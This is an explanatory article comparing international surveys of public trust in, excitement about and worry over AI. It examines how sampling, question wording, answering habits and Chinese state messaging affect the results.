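# Public trust in AI across countries and its effects on regulation and adoption

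## What the surveys measure and which countries come out as trusting

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is people's willingness to rely on AI systems, or their expectation that those systems will behave well. In surveys covering dozens of countries, people in much of Asia, Latin America and Africa report more trust in AI and more excitement about it than people in North America and much of Europe. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) found that 79% of respondents in Nigeria, 76% in India and 55% in Brazil were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 41% in the United States, 34% in Canada and 32% in Germany. Their University of Melbourne study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, received funding from the consulting firm KPMG.

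Japan and Norway are exceptions to the broad pattern. Japan was at 28%, lower than any Western country except Finland, while Norway, at 54%, was almost level with Brazil. Any explanation of the pattern must also account for these cases. The main candidates are question format, the way people habitually answer surveys, state messaging, media coverage, economic experience, and general trust in institutions.

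Governments and companies care about these differences mostly because they might affect adoption and regulation. Adoption, also called diffusion, is the share of a population that uses AI tools and the growth of that share. Worried voters may press for AI laws, and those laws may in turn reassure them.

### Four attitudes that headlines merge

A headline about "trust in AI" can rest on any of four quite different questions.

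The narrowest kind of trust the surveys measure is trust in AI systems themselves. Gillespie and colleagues define it as "a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system", and they asked about relying on a system's output and giving it personal information. On average across the 47 countries, 46% were willing. The researchers also asked whether AI systems are trustworthy, which respondents can affirm without taking any risk, and 58% said yes. Even within one questionnaire, the share who judged AI trustworthy was 12 percentage points higher than the share willing to depend on it.

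AI optimism is the expectation that AI will do more good than harm, or a feeling of excitement or hope about it. Concern is worry or nervousness about AI. Across the 47 countries, 68% felt optimistic and 61% felt worried, so many people must have felt both. The scoring makes this overlap more likely, because respondents rated each emotion on a five-point scale and anyone who felt it "moderately" or more was counted. Opinion looks more divided when people are asked to weigh the benefits against the risks. In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, a summary of the same study, 38% of people in advanced economies say the benefits outweigh the risks, 37% say the reverse, and 25% see a balance.

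Trust in AI companies can differ from both of these, most clearly in South Korea. In the 2026 AI Monitor, a yearly survey by the polling company Ipsos (2026), 74% of South Koreans said AI products excite them, but only 36% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data.

Surveys also measure trust to regulate, which is confidence that a named government or body will regulate AI well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compendium of AI data, reproduces the answers from the 2025 Ipsos survey. Only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in that survey. The average was 54%, and Singapore (81%) and Indonesia (76%) were near the top. Wanting regulation doesn't imply this trust, since a person could want strict rules either because AI frightens them or because they trust the state to write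 good ones. In the Melbourne study, 70% thought AI regulation was necessary and 43% thought current laws were adequate.

### Who answers, and how to read the percentages

A probability sample, in which every adult has a known chance of selection, is the best way to learn what a whole population thinks. Interviewers usually reach these people by phone or in person, which is slow and expensive. The Ipsos and Melbourne studies both used online panels, made up of people who have signed up to take internet surveys. In rich countries, where nearly everyone is online, a panel can represent the general population reasonably well once the pollster balances it by age, sex and region. In poorer countries, panels over-represent urban, educated people with internet access.

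The distortion can be very large. In the Melbourne study, 87% of Indian respondents had a university degree, as did 78% in Nigeria and 76% in China, compared with 31% in Germany. The United Arab Emirates sample was 68% male, with a mean age of 35.

Ipsos acknowledges the same problem. It treats its samples in 17 of its 32 countries as representative of adults under 75, and warns that the other 15 reflect the more "connected" part of the population. A majority of respondents are excited about AI products in 13 countries, and all of these except South Korea have connected samples. Most of the countries that appear enthusiastic are therefore ones where Ipsos mainly reached better-off people, although the other three countries with connected samples, Chile, Ireland and Israel, all fall below 50%.

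This probably pushes their figures upward. Ipsos finds that higher earners are the most positive about AI and the least nervous, and Gillespie and colleagues find more trust among people who are younger, richer or university-educated. The Melbourne team found that the gap between emerging and advanced economies remained after adjusting for age and education. But the adjustment in effect compares Indian graduates with German graduates, so it cannot show what villagers who never joined a panel think.

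In the Melbourne study, 80% of respondents in emerging economies said they used AI at least every few months, against 58% in advanced ones. But Stanford HAI notes that measures of adoption across whole populations show higher use in richer countries. If the panels exaggerate use in poorer countries, they may well exaggerate trust there too, though nobody has measured by how much.

Acquiescence and self-censorship can also distort survey results. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, and it varies between countries. In Thailand, 77% of respondents told Ipsos that AI products excite them and 61% that AI products make them nervous, compared with 47% and 31% in Japan. Thais may feel more of both, or they may agree more readily with survey statements. Self-censorship is giving the answer that seems safe or approved instead of one's own view, and it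 is a particular concern where a government has made AI a national priority.

Finally, surveys can summarize many answers as one number in several ways. The Ipsos "global average" is the plain mean of the country results, so Ireland counts as much as India. A median is the middle value when the countries are ranked. Stanford HAI cites a Pew Research Center median of 53% trusting the European Union to regulate AI, which means that 53% was the result in the middle country of the 25. A net score is the percentage giving a positive answer minus the percentage giving a negative one. It can distinguish countries with the same percentage of positive answers. In both Poland and Sweden, 47% told Ipsos that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, but 31% of Poles and 41% of Swedes disagreed, so the net scores are +16 and +6.

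### Excitement and nervousness in spring 2026

Ipsos interviewed 23,532 adults online in 32 countries for its latest AI Monitor between 20 March and 3 April 2026. It interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 15 countries and about 500 in each of the rest. Respondents agreed or disagreed with statements such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me excited", and with the same statement ending in "nervous".

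*Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), Ipsos' own summary of its survey, reports that on average 51% of respondents were excited about AI and 50% were nervous. The shares were 64% excited and 52% nervous in the Asia-Pacific region, 56% and 47% in Latin America, 39% and 50% in Europe, and 29% and 65% in North America (here just the United States and Canada). According to the summary, the same people often feel both. Respondents under 35 were the most excited age group (56%) and also the most nervous (52%).

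The regional averages combine countries whose answers differ widely. Ipsos puts Australia and New Zealand in Asia-Pacific, although their answers are close to Canada's. In Australia 36% were excited and 67% nervous, and in New Zealand 40% were excited and 65% nervous. Without those two countries, excitement in the region averages 71%, and nervousness falls to 49%. Answers also vary within Europe, with 62% nervous in Britain, 41% in Germany and 37% in Poland, which is below the figure for China (40%).

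In Stanford HAI's yearly averages, the share of people who say AI products make them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and it has stayed within a couple of points of 52% since. Ipsos links the increase to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The set of countries varies slightly each year, so small changes in the average aren't meaningful.

Optimism about AI may be declining. Ipsos has figures for both 2025 and 2026 in 28 countries, not including China and India. The share of people who agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks fell in 17 of these countries, rose in seven and did not change in four.

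Ipsos gives its precision as plus or minus 3.5 points for a sample of 1,000 and 5 points for a sample of 500. A change between two years carries the error of both samples, so if the 2025 samples were the same size, a shift must be roughly 5 points in the larger countries and 7 in the smaller ones to be distinguishable from sampling error. Germany's fall from 49% to 37% is well beyond that threshold. The falls in Indonesia (85% to 77%) and Canada (40% to 34%) also exceed it, while those in Britain and the Netherlands, both 5 points, are borderline. None of the seven rises is large enough. The fact that 17 countries fell and seven rose is some evidence of a wider decline, though not much, because a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in sixteen if opinion had not moved anywhere.

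Germany's one-year fall erased the 12-point rise in optimism that Stanford HAI recorded there between 2022 and 2025.

### Willingness to trust AI systems

Ipsos does not simply ask people whether they trust AI, so the Melbourne study is a better source on that question, although it is older. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with 1,001 to 1,098 respondents in each country. They found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. People in emerging economies were also more likely to be optimistic (82% compared with 61%) and less likely to be worried (56% compared with 64%).

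"Emerging" is the International Monetary Fund's label and does not mean poor. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are in the group and rank near the top for trust, at 65% and 62%. Poland is also in the group, but 41% of people there were willing to trust AI, the same as in the United States.

The researchers showed each respondent a description of one kind of AI, chosen at random from four: AI in general, generative AI (systems that create text or images on request), AI that helps doctors with diagnosis, and AI that helps managers hire and promote. They then asked "How willing are you to trust AI", followed by the name of that application. A country's score therefore combines answers about all four kinds, and people were more willing to trust the medical systems (52%) than the hiring systems (42%).

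Respondents answered on a seven-point scale from completely unwilling to completely willing, and everyone from "somewhat willing" upward counts as trusting. This makes countries look further apart than they are. Counted this way, 76% of Indians and 41% of Americans are trusting, which suggests that the two countries hold opposed views. Their average scores are 5.2 and 3.8, a real difference of 1.4 points, but the American average is close to the neutral score of 4.

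The table compares 11 countries that appear in both surveys. The trust column comes from Gillespie and colleagues, and the other three percentage columns come from Ipsos. The last column gives Ipsos's description of its samples.

| Country | "How willing are you to trust AI …?" (% willing, Nov 2024–Jan 2025) | "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me excited" (% agree, Mar–Apr 2026) | "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous" (% agree, Mar–Apr 2026) | "I trust that companies that use artificial intelligence will protect my personal data" (% agree, Mar–Apr 2026) | Ipsos sample |
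|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 76 | 79 | 63 | 74 | connected |
| China | 68 | 83 | 40 | 73 | connected |
| South Africa | 62 | 68 | 53 | 61 | connected |
| Brazil | 55 | 52 | 41 | 43 | connected |
| Singapore | 50 | 61 | 58 | 52 | connected |
| South Korea | 44 | 74 | 40 | 36 | general |
| Britain | 42 | 29 | 62 | 37 | general |
| United States | 41 | 33 | 64 | 34 | general |
| Canada | 34 | 26 | 67 | 27 | general |
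| Germany | 32 | 37 | 41 | 42 | general |
| Japan | 28 | 47 | 31 | 30 | general |

India, China and South Africa score high on every positive measure, and Canada scores low. The order of the other countries depends on the question, so a single scale from "pro-AI" to "anti-AI" would hide most of the differences between them. Germans are less willing than Britons to trust AI systems, but they are also far less nervous about them and more inclined to trust companies with their data. Japan has the lowest trust in the table and the lowest nervousness, so its low trust does not seem to come from fear. India has the highest trust but is about as nervous as the United States.

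### How trust could be linked to use and to law

If a country has high trust in AI and heavy use of it, people may have taken up the tools because they already trusted them, or come to trust them after finding them helpful. A third factor, such as income or general trust in institutions, could also affect both without either affecting the other. Or the country may be high on both by coincidence.

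The same possibilities apply to law. Public worry about AI might push legislators to act, or a law might make people trust AI more once it is in force. Trust in government might make AI laws easier to pass and also make people more confident in the technology the government promotes. Or legislators might write AI laws for reasons of trade and industrial policy, while the public hardly notices.

A single survey at one date cannot establish whether trust leads people to use AI, use leads them to trust it, or other factors, such as youth and education, lead to both. Gillespie and colleagues report a correlation of 0.48 between trusting AI and using it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is fairly strong for a link between attitudes and behaviour, but any of the three explanations could produce it. They also fitted a statistical model of what drives trust, and the strongest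 predictor was confidence in institutions, meaning current laws and safeguards and the organisations that develop and use AI. But in a model of this kind the researchers choose beforehand which factor influences which, and they warn that their data cannot establish causes.

Surveys that put the same questions to new samples show how a country's responses change over time. The Melbourne team asked some of its questions in 17 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. By the end of 2024, the share of employees who used AI at work had risen from 54% to 67%. Over the same period, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who felt worried rose from 49% to 62%. In Japan, willingness to rely on AI fell from 43% to 21%.

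This pattern is hard to reconcile with the view that a country must trust AI more before it will use it more. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that using AI lowered people's trust by showing them its limits. That is plausible, but the news about AI also changed in those two years, and the two samples contained different people. The employees who started using AI could have been the more trusting ones, while trust fell among everyone else. Many may also have had little choice, since the share reporting that their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%.

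Some people use AI without much trust. Ipsos asked respondents whether they agreed with the statement "I don't always trust AI tools, but I use them anyway", and 63% did on average. Agreement was highest in China (79%) and lowest in the United States (49%). This order seems backwards because the statement combines two claims, one about trust and one about use. A person who never uses AI should disagree with it, and so should a person who uses AI and trusts it completely.

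A panel study (not to be confused with an online panel) would do better, because researchers question the same people repeatedly and can see the order of events. They could check whether people who trusted AI in the first round were more likely to have started using it by the second, and whether new users grew more trusting afterwards. Even then, trust and use could have a common cause, such as a new job that introduces people to the tools and improves their opinion of them.

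Only an experiment deals with that properly, because chance decides who gets which treatment. The Melbourne questionnaire contains a small one, in which the researchers assigned the four kinds of AI at random. Apart from sampling error, the 10-point gap between medical and hiring systems must therefore come from the application itself, not from differences in who answered. Experiments are limited in scale, though. Researchers can randomly vary a question, a message or access to a chatbot, but they cannot randomly assign AI laws to countries. For law, the best available evidence is usually a comparison of public opinion before and after a law passes, alongside the change in opinion in similar countries that passed none.

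## Why Pew and Gallup seem to disagree: how questions and answering habits shape the results

In September 2026, the American pollsters Pew Research Center and Gallup published surveys of attitudes to AI less than a week apart, each covering 37 countries. Their results seem to contradict each other. In Pew's survey, a median of 37% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, and 41% felt both equally (The News International, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026). In Gallup's, more people expressed positive feelings than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026).

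Both results can be correct, because many people are hopeful and worried at once, and Pew and Gallup asked them to report those mixed feelings in different ways.

### What each survey asked

Pew interviewed more than 50,000 people between February and June 2026. In the American version of its question, published in full in Pew Research Center (2026), respondents say how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel: "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or "equally concerned and excited". Pew randomly swaps the first two answers so neither has the advantage of always coming first, but the "equally" answer always comes last.

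Pew uses probability samples. For the previous round, in spring 2025, *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) describes phone interviews in 13 countries and face-to-face interviews in ten. In Australia and the United States, Pew used panels whose members it or its partners had recruited at random, unlike panels that anyone can join.

Gallup put its questions in the World Poll, a yearly survey that normally draws probability samples and reaches people by phone or in person. Pew and Gallup both aim to represent whole populations, so online panels are probably not the reason they disagree. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) covers the first 37 countries of a Gallup study that will eventually include about 140. Gallup's partner in the study is Microsoft, which sells AI products.

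Both surveys happen to cover 37 countries, but the lists overlap only in part. Pew's includes France, for example, and Gallup's includes Egypt.

Gallup tested its questions before using them. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe 48 cognitive interviews, in which an interviewer asks people how they understood a draft question and arrived at their answer. In the last two months of 2025, local interviewers spoke to both AI users and non-users in Britain, India, Colombia and South Africa.

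One draft question, "does AI make you feel more hopeful or more worried?", was much like Pew's but had no middle answer. People had plenty to say but disliked having to choose. An Indian woman described herself as "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A British participant was relaxed about their own prospects but worried about jobs for early-career workers. A South African business owner was proud of using ChatGPT, which he called his 15th employee, but also said AI might kill us all. Gallup replaced the question with separate yes/no questions about whether AI makes people feel happy, sad, worried and so on.

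The interviews also changed how Gallup defines AI. A general definition, about computers doing things that usually require human thinking, confused people more than it helped. Most participants took "AI" to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called any AI tool "ChatGPT". So Gallup now describes common uses, such as writing text, making images and answering questions, and names tools that people in each country are likely to know. This makes the question easier to understand, but it makes answers somewhat harder to compare across countries because people hear different examples. It also directs everyone towards generative AI, whereas Pew's phrase "in daily life" could bring to mind workplace surveillance or driverless cars as well.

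Finally, Gallup asks whether people have heard of AI and skips the later questions for those who have not. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that 81% had heard of it in the median country. Gallup's results on feelings about AI therefore leave out roughly one adult in five in a typical country.

Gault also reports that 43% use AI daily, which is almost certainly a mistake. ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026), a news agency story about the same survey, reports that on average 57% have never used AI, so 43% is the share who have used it at least once. Many of the people with positive feelings about AI must therefore have never used it.

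### One population, two headlines

The following example divides 100 hypothetical adults by their feelings about AI to show how the two formats can produce opposite headlines. The numbers are invented, but they match Pew's 2026 medians of 37% and 41%, and its 2025 median of 16% for people who are more excited.

| What they feel about AI | People | Answer in Pew's format | Answer in Gallup's format |
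|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful and not worried | 16 | more excited | positive only |
| Hopeful and worried in equal measure | 41 | equally both | positive and negative |
| Hopeful, but more worried | 27 | more concerned | positive and negative |
| Worried and not hopeful | 10 | more concerned | negative only |
| Neither | 6 | no answer | neither |

In Pew's format, 37 people are more concerned than excited and 16 are more excited than concerned, so concern leads by 21 points. In Gallup's format, 84 people report a positive feeling (16 + 41 + 27) and 78 report a negative one (41 + 27 + 10), so positive feelings lead by 6 points.

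The difference comes from the 27 people who are hopeful but more worried. Pew counts them all as concerned. Gallup's format adds them to both sides, so they cancel out, as do the 41 whose feelings are balanced. The lead there depends only on the 16 people who are just hopeful and the 10 who are just worried. So worry leads in Pew's format, which measures which feeling is stronger, and hope leads in Gallup's, which measures which feeling is more common.

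Something like this seems to happen in real countries. Diego-Rosell told Gault that Canada, Britain and the Netherlands rank near the top for worry. But negative feelings outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine, so positive feelings must have at least matched negative ones in the first three countries. In Pew's 2025 survey, concern led excitement by 36 points in Canada, 26 in Britain and 18 in the Netherlands. In the same countries, a year or so apart, the answer changes direction with the format. Across all 25 countries in that survey, excitement led concern only in Israel (29% to 21%) and South Korea (22% to 16%).

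The choice of feelings also affects the results. A technology can more easily make people worried than sad, so if Gallup had asked only about worry as a negative feeling, it might have found fewer countries with a positive balance. General mood may also affect the answers. Diego-Rosell suggests that people already under a lot of stress may carry some of it into their feelings about AI, which could partly explain the results in Egypt and Palestine.

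Gallup's trust question asks only whether AI provides accurate information, and some people who felt positive about AI said they did not trust it to do that. People are also more cautious in what they expect from AI than in how they feel about it. Chalfant reports that in 25 of the 37 countries, a majority of adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, but a majority expected it to benefit their country in only 18.

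In the United States, a much larger share of people gave a positive answer about AI in a poll that offered no middle option. In June 2026, 52% of Americans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI, 37% said they were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were more excited. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares this with a Quinnipiac University phone poll from March 2026, in which 55% expected AI to do more harm and 34% more good. The positive share is nearly four times as high in the Quinnipiac poll, while the negative share is about the same. If the two questions measured the same opinion, this would mean that most Americans in Pew's middle group lean positive when they have to choose. But expecting good isn't quite the same as feeling excited, so some of the difference probably comes from what the polls asked about.

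Roser compares five American surveys, all with probability samples, and negative views lead in every one. American opinion is lopsided enough that question wording doesn't change which view leads, but it can in countries where opinion is more evenly split.

### Pew's 2025 and 2026 results

Pew's median for "more concerned" rose from 34% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, while the median for "equally" went from 42% to 41%. The small rise may not mean that concern grew, because a median can move when the list of countries changes. The 2025 survey covered 25 countries and the 2026 survey covered 37, with additions including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore and Sri Lanka.

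Comparing the same country in both years avoids this problem. In the United States, the share who were more concerned went from 50% to 52% and the share who were more excited went from 10% to 9%, both within sampling error. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) does report "growing concern in some places". The longer list of countries may even have hidden part of the increase, since four of the five additions named above are middle-income, and concern in 2025 was somewhat lower in Pew's middle-income countries.

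### Yes-saying and the middle of the scale

Ipsos asks people whether they agree with statements, unlike Pew and Gallup. Some people tend to agree regardless of what a statement says, a habit called acquiescence, which can raise both the "excited" and the "nervous" percentages in Ipsos's results.

Subtracting the nervous share from the excited share helps correct for yes-saying. Suppose 50% of a country's people are actually excited and 40% are nervous, a net score of +10. If yes-saying adds 15 points to each, Ipsos would record 65% and 55%, and the net score would still be +10.

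In practice the bias is unlikely to be equal, because yes-saying only affects people who would otherwise have disagreed. If 30% of those people agree anyway, the excited share rises from 50% to 65% and the nervous share from 40% to 58%. The nervous share rises more because more people would have disagreed with that statement, so the net score falls from +10 to +7. In general, if a share *a* of would-be disagreers agree anyway, the net score shrinks to (1 − *a*) times its true value, which brings it closer to zero but can't change its sign.

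Subtracting the share who are nervous from the share who are excited does not correct the results when people favour an approved answer instead of agreeing with everything. Suppose 50% of a country is excited and 40% is nervous. If 10% of respondents claimed excitement they did not feel and another 10% hid their nervousness, the survey would show 60% and 30%, and the net score would rise from +10 to +30. Self-censorship would have this effect. Subtraction also cannot correct answers to a question with no opposite, such as the Ipsos statement about trusting companies with personal data.

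Thailand is 30 points above Japan on both excitement and nervousness, so the two countries have the same net score (excitement minus nervousness) of +16. India's net score is also +16. Yes-saying could account for the entire difference between Thailand and Japan.

Yes-saying cannot explain why Americans, Canadians and Britons are so negative, with net scores from −31 to −41, and it cannot turn a negative balance into India's +16. Pew's question provides a second check because it doesn't ask people to agree with a statement. The table compares the two surveys in nine countries.

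| Country | Ipsos, online panels, Mar–Apr 2026: % "excited" minus % "nervous" | Pew, probability samples, Jan–June 2025: % "more excited" minus % "more concerned" | Pew: % "equally concerned and excited" |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | +34 | +6 | 61 |
| India | +16 | −3 | 39 |
| Japan | +16 | −12 | 55 |
| South Africa | +15 | −12 | 42 |
| Brazil | +11 | −38 | 37 |
| Germany | −4 | −12 | 53 |
| United States | −31 | −40 | 38 |
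| Britain | −33 | −26 | 46 |
| Canada | −41 | −36 | 45 |

The order is similar in both surveys, with South Korea and India at the top and the United States, Britain and Canada near the bottom. The correlation between the two columns of net scores is about 0.76. Only Brazil ranks very differently, with a slightly positive score in the Ipsos survey and one nearly as negative as the United States' in Pew's. The samples may explain this, since Ipsos describes its Brazilian sample as "connected" and Pew interviewed Brazilians face to face, though India and South Africa also have connected samples and rank roughly the same in both surveys.

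The last column suggests another answering habit. Only 31% of Japanese respondents told Ipsos that AI made them nervous, so at most 31% can have felt both excited and nervous. Yet 55% told Pew that they were equally concerned and excited. In Germany, at most 37% can have agreed with both Ipsos statements, but 53% chose Pew's middle answer. The surveys are a year apart, but opinion seems unlikely to have changed that much in a year. More likely, many people choose "equally" because they feel little either way or because the middle answer is comfortable. Pew's middle group therefore includes both people who are torn and people who are indifferent.

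A preference for mild answers could also affect the Melbourne study, which counts everyone from "somewhat willing" upward as trusting. Suppose that 40% of people in each of two countries lean towards trusting AI, but in the second country a quarter of them cautiously choose the neutral point. The study would then report 40% for the first country and 30% for the second. Japan's 28% could be a little too low for this reason. A habit of extreme answers would distort these percentages less, because "somewhat willing" and "completely willing" both count as trusting, but it would raise or lower a country's average score.

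One established way to test for these habits is to ask several questions about the same attitude and check whether people with the same overall attitude give the same answers in every country. If they do, the questions have what is called measurement equivalence. Another is to have everyone rate the same imaginary person, such as someone who uses a chatbot for recipes but never for medical advice. If Japanese respondents rate this person as less trusting than Indian respondents do, researchers can adjust for how each group uses the scale. With only a single question like Pew's, researchers have no other answers to compare the responses with.

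### Translated words

"Excited" is hard to translate. The German "aufgeregt" can mean excited or nervous, and the French "excité" has a sexual sense, so a translator has to pick a similar word such as "enthusiastic". Small differences in strength between these words could shift a country's result by several points.

This is a particular problem for theories about the English-speaking countries, because Americans, Britons, Canadians and Australians mostly answer the original English wording and are also unusually negative. Perhaps people admit to being "nervous" more easily in English than to its equivalent in other languages. Singapore is some evidence against this, because English is the main language of its schools and government, and its net score in the Ipsos survey is +3. Pew asks whether people are "concerned" instead of "nervous", and the English-speaking countries are still among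 the most negative, but so are Italy, Brazil and Greece, where nearly everyone answers in another language.

### Missing answers and missing people

In Pew's 2025 survey, India's three percentages add up to only 74%, so about a quarter of respondents there gave none of the three answers, compared with a fifth in Nigeria and Turkey. India's low figure for concern (19%) is therefore less certain than it looks. If everyone who gave none of the three answers were mainly concerned, the true figure would be 45%, the same as Canada's.

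*Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) notes that in several countries, older people, less educated people and those who are online less often were less likely to answer. Members of these groups who do answer tend to be more concerned, so Pew probably understates concern in the countries with many missing answers.

Other people answer without knowing what the question is about. In Kenya, 49% told Pew that they had heard nothing at all about AI, but only 9% gave no answer about concern and excitement. So at least 40% of Kenyan adults said how they felt about something they had never heard of, as did at least 38% of adults in Indonesia. Gallup would have skipped all of these people because its results cover only those who have at least heard of AI. Pew's cover the whole population, including people who guessed, which is another reason not to expect the two surveys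 to match in poorer countries.

Online panels have the opposite weakness, because they miss people who know little about AI. Pew's Greek results give a sense of how much this could matter. Among Greeks who are online almost constantly, 20% were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of everyone else. The national figure of 47% implies that only about one Greek in six is online that often. If half of a panel were, it would show 36% concerned, 11 points too low, even if everyone answered honestly.

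Roser left out polls from panels that anyone can join, and cites one that suggested a fifth of Americans under 30 believed the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel and got 3%. Some people probably click through these surveys for the reward, and if they tend to click "agree", they look just like yes-sayers. Most questions about AI are less extreme, and errors this large are unlikely to be typical, but the example is a reason to distrust a difference of a few points between two panels.

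### How much of the gap between countries survives

Pew's survey also shows a contrast between the English-speaking countries and the rest, but a smaller one. In the table above, the average Ipsos net score for the United States, Britain and Canada is 50 points below the average for the other six countries. In Pew's survey the gap is 22 points. It is smaller partly because Pew offers a middle answer, which about four people in ten choose, and partly because of Brazil. But a 22-point gap in probability samples, on a question that yes-saying cannot affect, is still strong evidence of a real difference.

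The contrast between rich and poor countries holds up much less well. In Pew's 2025 survey, the median share of people mainly concerned was 36% in the 16 high-income countries and 31% in the nine middle-income ones. Excluding people who gave no answer narrows the gap, to 37% and 34%. The median share mainly excited was about 16% in both groups. But in the Melbourne study, trust in AI was 18 points higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones. Trust and excitement are different attitudes, and the lists of countries differ, so the two results don't contradict each other outright. Still, a good part of the enthusiasm reported in poorer countries probably comes from surveying their most educated and connected people.

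Some of the remaining income gap in Pew's data could come from the interview method. Pew interviewed people face to face in all nine middle-income countries and by phone in nearly all the rich ones, and people may be more reluctant to sound negative in front of an interviewer.

Worry about AI extends beyond the West, although Diego-Rosell told Gault that it "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon". In Pew's 2025 survey, 48% of Brazilians were mainly concerned, about the same as Australians. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analyses a survey of about 42,000 adults in 29 countries by the International Social Survey Programme, a collaboration of research institutes. The survey asked how worried people were that AI and other machines would take over many human jobs within ten years. The share who were worried was highest in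 the Philippines, at 82%, and near the lowest in Finland, at 43%. Fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026, so people in some countries answered before ChatGPT was widely known and others long after.

Bautista and colleagues also found that only 5 to 7% of the variation in answers lies between countries, with the rest between people in the same country. This is compatible with large national differences. On the jobs question, where the average was 60%, it implies that about two thirds of countries fall between roughly 50% and 70%. Someone's country is therefore a weak guide to their own view, but national averages can still be useful for understanding a country's politics. The calculation doesn't separate real differences from answering habits, so some of the 5 to 7% could come from those habits.

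China is the largest country with very high enthusiasm, but that enthusiasm is hard to check in these ways. Its net score of +43 in the Ipsos survey is higher than South Korea's, but it comes from an online sample of connected people, and China was in neither Pew's 2025 survey nor the 29-country one. A habit of giving the approved answer could turn a negative balance into a score that high, although yes-saying could not.

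## China: high trust, state messaging and dense regulation

In Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), 87% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in the United Kingdom and 32% in the United States. Edelman, an American public-relations firm, surveyed about 1,000 people online in each country between 17 and 27 October 2025.

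| Country | Trust AI (%) | Change since November 2023 (points) | Enthusiastic or passionate about AI's growing use (%) | Resistant or hesitant (%) | Employees who use AI at work at least weekly (%) | Expect generative AI to leave "people like me" behind (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 87 | +9 | 54 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Brazil | 67 | +14 | 35 | 24 | 61 | 32 |
| Germany | 39 | +6 | 16 | 42 | 38 | 49 |
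| United Kingdom | 36 | +10 | 18 | 46 | 37 | 58 |
| United States | 32 | +2 | 17 | 49 | 37 | 54 |

Edelman asked about trust on a nine-point scale and counts the top four points as trust. Respondents described their feelings about the growing use of AI with one of five words: resistant, hesitant, comfortable, enthusiastic or passionate. In Edelman's headline figures, 54% of Chinese respondents and 17% of Americans "embrace" AI, meaning they chose one of the last two words. Edelman labels the first two "reject", which is too strong a word for hesitancy. Roughly a third of people in both countries chose "comfortable", so about half of Americans and nine in ten Chinese respondents were at least comfortable with the growing use of AI. At least a third of Chinese respondents trusted AI without being enthusiastic about it.

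Employees in China and Brazil were equally likely to use AI at work every week, although trust was 20 points lower in Brazil. Weekly use also barely differed among Germany, Britain and the United States. Trust and use are therefore correlated between these two groups of countries, but not within them.

Edelman compares its results with November 2023, when 78% of Chinese respondents trusted AI. In between, in early 2025, Axios' *Trust in AI is much higher in China than in the U.S* reported Edelman figures of 72% for China and 32% for the United States. The Chinese figure is close to the 68% that Gillespie and colleagues found at around the same time. After Edelman's 72% reading, Chinese trust seems to have jumped by 15 points within about a year. The success of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025 may have helped, but trust also rose by 10 points in Germany and 8 in Britain over the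 same period, so part of the rise probably had causes outside China.

### State messaging

The Chinese government's "AI Plus" policy aims to put AI into nearly every part of the economy and public services. In August 2025, a guideline from the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets give the government a clear interest in public trust.

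The Communist Party also controls the main news outlets. China Media Project, a research group, describes a front page of the party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, that presented AI under a heading about Xi Jinping's concern and its results "on the ground". Lingua Sinica (2026) reports that China's internet regulator helped to organise a media forum in March 2026 on using AI to produce and spread "positive energy", the party's term for upbeat coverage in place of criticism.

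State media also report on the public's optimism. In September 2026, Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) reported that 69% of Chinese people think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, without naming the survey. It attributed this optimism to practical benefits, legal safeguards and familiarity with rapid change. Twelve days later, CGTN's *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026) reported a favourable Pew result. People who follow this news learn which opinion of AI is normal, and that could affect both what they think and what they tell pollsters.

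Between 2015 and 2018, before chatbots, articles about AI on WeChat, the country's main messaging and publishing app, largely matched the official view. Zeng, Chan and Schäfer, in *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?*, compared about 140,000 articles from WeChat and the *People's Daily* website and found the two "surprisingly similar", with companies and political figures dominating both. They had expected writers on WeChat to challenge the official view. Censorship could explain the similarity, but so could company publicity, which reaches both state and commercial outlets.

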